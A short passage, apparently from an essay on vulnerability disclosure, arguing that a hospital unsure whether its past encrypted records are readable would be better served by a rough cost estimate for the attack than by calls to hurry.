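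The hospital also cannot tell whether anyone can read the records it sent last year, or whether it should warn its patients. It would be wrong to tell them that their records are exposed, because nobody has said so. A rough cost range for the attack, such as "more than $10 million a key", would be more useful to this hospital than another appeal to hurry. It would settle the question of the pumps for now and reveal much less than the method would.
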